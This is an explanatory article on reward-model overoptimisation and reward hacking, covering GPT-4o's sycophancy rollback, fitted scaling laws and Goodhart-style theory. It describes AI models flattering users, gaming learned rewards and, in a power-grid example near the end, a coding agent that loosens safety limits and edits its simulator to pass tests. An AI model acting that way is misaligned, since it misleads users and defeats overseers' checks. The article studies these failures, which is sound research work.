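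After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the user numbers look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to early trials. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of sycophancy or verbal tics in the newest models as of October 2026, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much has improved.

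One remedy in the first post was to let users choose from several default personalities. Nerdy later became one such option, and the reward designed for it produced the goblins.

### Overoptimisation or a biased reward?

Both diagnoses come from OpenAI, which trained the models. Outsiders have had no access to the reward models, and OpenAI has not published data showing how true quality changed during either training run. The goblin diagnosis is better supported, because OpenAI compared scores on the same tasks and tracked the habit during training. It called its GPT-4o diagnosis an early assessment.

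Lambert presents the GPT-4o update as an example of overoptimisation. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will always increase whichever objective is easiest to increase. But the user trial suggests a different explanation. If the policy had found answers that the thumbs reward scored too highly, users in the trial should have disliked them. They apparently liked the update, so the reward may have predicted their approval quite accurately. The mistake would then be treating immediate approval as a measure of good advice.

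Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of bias. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with probability p. Let g be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user, and let β be the strength of optimisation (the inverse of the KL penalty's weight). For weak optimisation, the probability of agreeing changes by approximately

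β × p × (1 − p) × g

With p = 0.2, g = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the model's rate of agreement rises from 20% to about 24%. In the invented example of answer length, the reward was right up to 200 words and caused harm only beyond that point. A reward biased towards agreement has no such safe range for agreement, which increases as soon as optimisation begins, although other qualities may improve at the same time.

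To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest. The answers may differ from what the model would write without such instructions, and the reward models were not OpenAI's. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary preference data can produce a reward for agreeing with errors.

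The GPT-4o case therefore looks more like a reward model accurately learning a bias in users' ratings than like strict overoptimisation. More thumbs ratings would correct a reward model that predicted users' ratings poorly, but not one that already predicted them well. OpenAI could test this by scoring the advice and sycophancy of versions of the model saved during training. It would indicate overoptimisation if the advice improved at first and then got worse, and a biased reward if sycophancy grew from the first updates.

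The goblins are harder to classify. Within the Nerdy personality, they resemble a surface feature taken to an extreme, like the apologies in the laboratory case. If a goblin metaphor did make an individual answer more playful, the reward scored that answer correctly, and its only fault was not accounting for repetition. Outside the Nerdy personality, the term overoptimisation doesn't fit, because the Nerdy reward never scored those answers. The goblins there were a side effect of training on a different prompt and reusing the answers from that training.

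## How does true quality change as the learned reward is pushed up?

A policy's true quality rises before it falls under overoptimisation, so researchers can detect the problem only by measuring true quality at many points during optimisation. Human judgement is usually too expensive for this, because neighbouring points differ only slightly in quality and each needs many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

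### A reward model in place of people

They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons.
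3. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both scores.

The gold score did not affect the fourth step. Gao and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. They turned off the KL penalty, except in a separate experiment on the penalty.

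For best-of-n, a single large batch of answers is enough to estimate the whole curve. OpenAI describes a method that takes every possible subset of n answers from the batch, picks the answer with the highest learned reward in each, and averages the gold scores of those picks. With three answers and n = 2, for example, the top-ranked answer is picked from two of the three pairs and the middle answer from the other. The estimate is therefore two-thirds of the top answer's gold score plus one-third of the middle answer's.

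Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n kept for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

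With 10 samples the proxy picked the right answer, and with 100 it picked a worse one that it scored much higher. The gold score then recovered. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a clean curve appears only in averages over many questions.

### Two fitted laws

On average, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed a different formula for each method:

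Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite at zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix that, but the revised formula predicted the later part of the curve much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

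They made one prediction in advance. After choosing the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fitted well. This is good evidence, but the extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, because sixty times as many samples increased d only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula.

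### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n formula is a parabola with slope a − 2bd. The slope is zero at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b)

At twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400.

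| n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

True quality changes little over a wide range of sample counts around its peak. Best-of-100 gets 94% of the maximum, and best-of-60,000 still gets 93%. The entire gain would be lost only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples per question. With these values, someone using best-of-n would run out of money long before overoptimisation did serious damage.

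For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b·d

At the peak, a − b·log d equals b, which simplifies the expression for the height. The gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

The exponential makes this peak sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. Reducing b by 10% moves it to 35 nats and raises the score to 2.13. A 10% reduction in b moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A small error in estimating b for a reinforcement-learning run can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one, even if the formula is exactly right.

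### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. With the policy and the data fixed, b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model's parameter count grew. For reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed, so the researchers could describe the effect of size through b alone. In the invented best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 25 nats. Reaching that peak would take too many samples to be practical, but the gold score for best-of-60,000 would rise from 1.16 to 2.16.

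More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that gives both answers a 50% probability has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over several model sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

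Larger reward models did not pass the threshold with less data than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

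### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to achieve the same gain and to overoptimise. This doesn't make it safer, because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to quality. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Certainly" and half with "Sure", and training leaves only "Certainly". The policy has moved 0.69 nats, but its answers are no better or worse. A small change aimed at the right behaviour, however, can greatly affect quality. Best-of-n changes the distribution only by selecting on the score, whereas reinforcement learning also picks up incidental changes over many updates.

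According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n may peak much earlier, so that figure can't be used as its limit.

The proxy score is a better measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

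KL divergence is an incomplete measure even for an ideal optimiser. It has a direction, because the average can run over outputs from the new policy or from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best possible gain under a KL penalty depends on the sum of both directions. The proof is short when the reward measured is the reward optimised. The ideal policy satisfies

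log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/w − log Z

where w is the penalty's weight and log Z is the same for every output. Averaging the left side over π gives the KL divergence in the usual direction. Averaging it over π_ref gives minus the divergence in the other direction. Subtracting the two averages removes log Z, so the gain in average reward equals w times the sum of the divergences. Two policies with the same usual KL divergence can therefore have different gains.

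### Does quality always rise and then fall?

An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n never makes quality worse on average. The damage depends on both the size of the proxy's errors and which outputs it scores too highly.

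The main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is that, for any bounded true reward, true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. It can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose outputs are either good (value 1) or worthless (value 0). When they are ranked by proxy score, the bottom half are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless and the top 0.1% are good. Average true quality then rises, falls and rises again, from 0.40 for a single sample to 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000. The theorem holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, which is plausible for many reward models but needs checking.

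Researchers keep finding this rise and fall, including in systems much newer than GPT-3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards that grade answers against a list of written criteria. In one run on medical questions, the gold score, measured on a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

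*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n increases. The problems have known answers, so the decline can't be an artefact of using a gold model to measure quality.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the equation for the ideal policy above and solves it for the reward:

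r(y) = w·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the reward model's training loss, and the policy also serves as the reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate score to exploit. They studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of the penalty weight. They measured true quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written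 ones.

With all three methods, letting the policy move further from its starting point improved the summaries up to a limit and then made them worse. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

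This effect of model size seems consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model. They found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimise, while policy size made little difference.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is better. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring win rates mean little.

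The decline is puzzling because DPO never samples new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues explain it by pointing out that many different policies can minimise the loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 5% and put the remaining 90% on C, which may be nonsense.

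In a small network trained on an artificial problem with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences missing from the data. In the language models, the usual training statistics gave little warning. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's own summaries.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

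Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The argument uses a simple model with a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks responses independently of their rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons.

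Two separate limits apply:

- **The KL budget.** Raising the average of a bell curve by Δ costs at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. A budget of K therefore buys a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so picking one of those yields an average reward. The policy can do no better than choose the best of the 2pM, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

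The smaller limit is the one that matters, so the gain is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already proved a limit proportional to √K for any reward whose extreme values are about as rare as a bell curve's, but the limit from the data is new.

To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. This uses all M comparisons and gives the full ranking of the set, so the policy can pick the best suitable response. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when both budgets are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The same growth rate holds with noisy labels, because each response's share of wins over many comparisons still ranks the responses well.

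They tested the formula using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

The peak closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 97–99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, but log M fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with error-free labels, against 99.2% for √(log M), and it did slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) rises only from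 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range the curves nearly coincide once each has its own fitted slope and intercept. The experiment therefore strongly supports slowly diminishing returns to data, but gives weaker support for the exact square root.

In theory, the KL budget K should be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. If p is 0.01, the recommended budget is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, with 100,000 comparisons, and 9.2 nats with a million. Ten times as much data therefore adds only 2.3 nats to the recommended budget and raises the ceiling σ√(2K) by about 15%. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to the amount of data.

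Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can be used to adjust a budget that already works but not to choose the first one. It also doesn't explain why quality falls. The ideal proxy in the theory is the average true reward given the data. Its errors cancel out on average, so true quality would stay flat as the budget grew. The decline in real experiments must come from errors that this proxy doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised version of KL-penalised training by reweighting the sampled responses, but they did not train any policies or use human preferences.

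### A gold model is not a person

Using a gold model in place of people deliberately excludes failures caused by flaws in people's ratings. If people reward flattery, as ChatGPT's users apparently did, a policy trained on a perfect model of their ratings will still learn to flatter. Gao and colleagues call this exclusion the main limitation of their work, because their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

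The gold model also resembles its proxies. All of Gao and colleagues' reward models used the GPT-3 architecture and started from similar training. If the gold model and a proxy both score the same kind of answer too highly, the gold score keeps rising after a person would see a decline, and the experiment understates the damage. The riddle may be an example, since the gold model gave the wrong answer, the pothole, 0.55 and the right answer, the sponge, 0.48. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family than their proxies, which should reduce shared errors, but language models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

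A stand-in for human raters can also be too consistent to reproduce overoptimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated human raters with GPT-4. With a single prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (66%), but training on its labels did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels. Overoptimisation appeared when the researchers used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation without any such noise, so noise isn't necessary for it. But how far a reward model can be optimised before true quality falls evidently depends on how its raters disagree, so quality may peak at a different point with human labels than with a gold model.

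## Why does a learned reward stop tracking the goal?

The fitted curves describe how true quality rises and falls, but they don't explain the fall. Theorists have proposed several explanations, which depend on different assumptions about the reward model's errors and about what the optimiser can reach.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together. The table gives examples for learned rewards.

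| Kind | Why the relation collapses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | Two answers are equally good, and the one whose wording happens to score higher wins |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie in a region where the old relation doesn't hold | Padding raises the score of answers far longer than any that raters saw |
| Causal | An action changes the proxy without improving the goal | A policy adds an apology but not the correction that raters valued |
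| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | A seller fills product pages with phrases that a judge model scores highly |

Whether the causal kind of failure occurs depends on how the score rises. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model scores only length. Best-of-n picks the longer answers among those the reference policy already writes, and these are more informative on average, so quality improves. If reinforcement learning instead teaches the policy to pad its answers, they get longer without becoming more informative. Gao and colleagues use the same example without separating the two cases. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal kind for interventions, and count errors that arise from selection alone as regressional or extremal.

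In the adversarial kind, as Gao and colleagues describe it, a policy actively manipulates its reward model. They judged their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted laws may break down for models that can.

### Noise alone causes disappointment, not decline

For the regressional kind, we can calculate exactly the average true value of outputs with a given score p. Let X be an output's true value, and let the reward model's score be P = X + Z, where Z is noise independent of X. Assume that X and Z are normally distributed and measured from their averages, so each has mean zero.

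Split X into a part proportional to the score, kP, and a remainder. Choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with P. Since Z is independent of X, the covariance of X and P is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). The right choice is therefore

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With bell curves, an uncorrelated remainder is also independent of the score, so it averages zero whatever the score is. Hence

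average true value at score p = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true value, the fraction is one half. The table shows what best-of-n then achieves when X and Z both have a standard deviation of one:

| n | Proxy score | True value | True value with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
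| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. But the true value still rises in every row, and it always will, because the fraction is positive.

Gao and colleagues prove this formula for normal noise and an approximate version for noise confined to a narrow band. They conclude that the decline in their experiments must come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of Goodhart effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the distribution does matter, because errors with heavier tails than the goal can make true value fall among the highest scores.

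Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest to beat and suggests "just use Bayes!" In this example, that means multiplying each score by k. The two views are compatible. Shrinking the scores makes the prediction right on average, which removes the disappointment. But if every score is equally noisy, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same output.

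Shrinking scores improves the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. If the true values have a variance of 1, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5. A score of 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0, which makes it the higher of the two.

### Outputs move away from the training data

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal kind. As optimisation proceeds, the policy's outputs move away from those that raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. In their formulas, the number b mainly reflects this effect. They think b falls steadily in larger reward models because those models extrapolate better.

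Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extrapolation can fail. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation may change. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed accurately in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

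A reward model can do well on test data and still fail when a policy is optimised against it, because test error is an average over the same kind of data the model was trained on. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one class of answers, which makes up a millionth of the data and which it scores 100 points too high. Its average error on the data is 0.0001 points. Best-of-100 sampling finds such an answer for about one prompt in 10,000. But if a policy is trained until it produces only these answers, the average error on its outputs is 100 points. Its KL divergence from a reference policy that writes answers like those in the data can be as little as ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

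Training would have to find those answers first, and a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one. Errors that raise the score gradually, such as a fixed number of points per extra word, are much easier to reach because every step towards them increases the reward.

Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues argued in 2024. Regret is the shortfall in true value compared with the best available policy. A simple guarantee exists if the data cover every possible output. Let q be the probability of the least likely output in the data, and let ε be the reward model's average absolute error. Let A be the output with the highest true value and B the output with the highest proxy score.

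1. B's proxy score is at least as high as A's. The true value of B can therefore fall short of A's by no more than the error on A plus the error on B.
2. Each of these errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least q. Their sum is therefore at most ε/q.
3. The regret is therefore at most ε/q.

This bound is useful for a question with a few fixed answers. If every answer makes up at least 10% of the data and the average error is 0.01 points, the regret is at most 0.1 points. For free text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, so q is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no achievable training error is small enough to make the bound useful.

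A learned reward can also stop tracking the goal without the policy producing unfamiliar outputs. Wahi points out that a reward model can be badly wrong about outputs the reference policy already produces, and that optimisation can exploit this by making them more common. The robot that opened the wrong drawer is a clear example because it sometimes did so before training.

### Rewards that leave something out

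*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system optimises a proxy reward as far as it can, but that reward depends on only some of the attributes.

If the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resources on one that the proxy includes.

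Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The table follows a system that starts with high diversity and well-being, using invented starting values:

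| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades help everyone, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.86. True utility therefore rises and then falls in this model, even though there is no noise and no error about the attributes the proxy includes.

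The paper's main theorem is stronger. It gives conditions under which true utility eventually drops below any level one cares to name:

- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.
- Large changes to the world in any direction must eventually become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical reason.

In the recommender example, true utility falls but not without limit, although the paper presents the example as meeting the theorem's conditions. Because the limit uses squares, a well-being of −5 counts as much towards it as +5, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. Whether true utility falls also depends on the starting point. If all four attributes had started at 1, full optimisation would have raised true utility from 4 to 14.14.

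The result does not hold if the system cannot affect the omitted attributes, since every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, published a review summary that includes a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. The result only partly applies to reward models. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so nobody has deliberately excluded a feature. But if raters couldn't check whether a citation was real, their choices contain little information about that, and the reward model in effect omits it.

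Rewarding something extra can do as much damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns M points, but the agent must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 per step. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, the real goal earns about M/1,000 per step. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and never reach the real one.

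### When can a proxy never mislead?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) looks for proxies that are safe however they are optimised. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean each room.

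That second proxy fails once the robot can choose at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and, one time in ten, the bedroom. The attic policy earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, while the kitchen policy earns 1.1 and 0.1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the optimiser can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless.

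The condition is so strict because expected reward is a weighted sum. For each action in each situation, one multiplies the reward by how often the policy takes that action there, then adds up the results. Two such sums with different weights generally disagree about some small change in behaviour, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because small changes in every direction remain possible. (Karwowski and colleagues, whose work Aouad and colleagues summarise, use similar geometry to explain when the best policy for the proxy and the best true policy part ways.)

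Language models sample their words at random, so the strict result applies to them. However, it also rules out some proxies that would do no harm when fully optimised. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 8. The ranking is perfect, and a policy that maximises the score always gives the best answer. The proxy is still hackable, because switching from a policy that always gives the middle answer to one that gives the best answer 20% of the time and the worst answer otherwise raises the average score from 1 to 1.6 but lowers the average true value from 1 to 0.4.

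Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts good behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, yet conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the definition gives no assurance that optimising a learned reward is safe.

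*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a threshold for the true reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the reward model with scores of 0, 1 and 8 is safe. But the definition also counts a proxy as safe if the policy that maximises it earns far less true reward than the best possible policy, as long as it still earns more than the reference policy.

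### Too many possible outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a reward must contain to be safe. Their agent fully understands its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, and most outcomes in their model are worth almost nothing.

An untrained robot knows nothing, so it falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot that pursues a random goal can rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be far worse. Catastrophic performance can be defined as anything below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

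The capable agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of pursuing a random goal, and p is the agent's chance of bringing about the most attainable outcome if it tries. The bound divides by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one in a million is, the proxy has to contain something like a million alternative plans.

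Write t for the threshold and v for the value of pursuing a random goal (plus half a standard deviation). Then

D = t·log₂(t/v) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))

With invented values of t = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. The rater's choice in each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion comparisons. At four seconds each, one person working without a break would take about 300 years to make them. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons.

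Reward models usually have information beyond the comparisons, because they start from language models whose training text contains a great deal about what people want.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A reward model, however, is useful because it generalises from some outputs to others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that p stays just as small if, whenever one outcome in a group is out of reach, the others are too.

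This is doubtful for broad groups. An agent that runs an electricity grid may be unable to produce one exact sequence of events, but it can probably keep the power on in some other way. If it could reach a given group half the time, the bound in the example would drop from 2.3 billion bits to under five. The theorem is therefore a strong argument only if good outcomes share little that a reward can capture.

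Marklund and colleagues illustrate the possible danger with a power grid. A coding agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulated tests. Because protective shutdowns cause most outages, it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid each trick once they knew about it, but could not list them all beforehand.

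The same model also predicts an initial improvement under a mild condition. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy weakly enough does better than an ignorant policy.

### Imperfect rewards that do no harm

An imperfect reward can still work. The scores of 0, 1 and 8 leave the ranking intact, as a constant error would, so best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with a perfect reward model. Any single score discards information about an output, but Wahi notes that it can preserve the order a particular task needs.

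The effect of best-of-n sampling on true value depends on the average true value of the reference policy's outputs at each proxy score. With normally distributed noise, that average keeps rising with the proxy score, so increasing n never lowers the expected true value. If the average drops at the highest proxy scores, choosing from many samples can undo the gains from choosing from a few.

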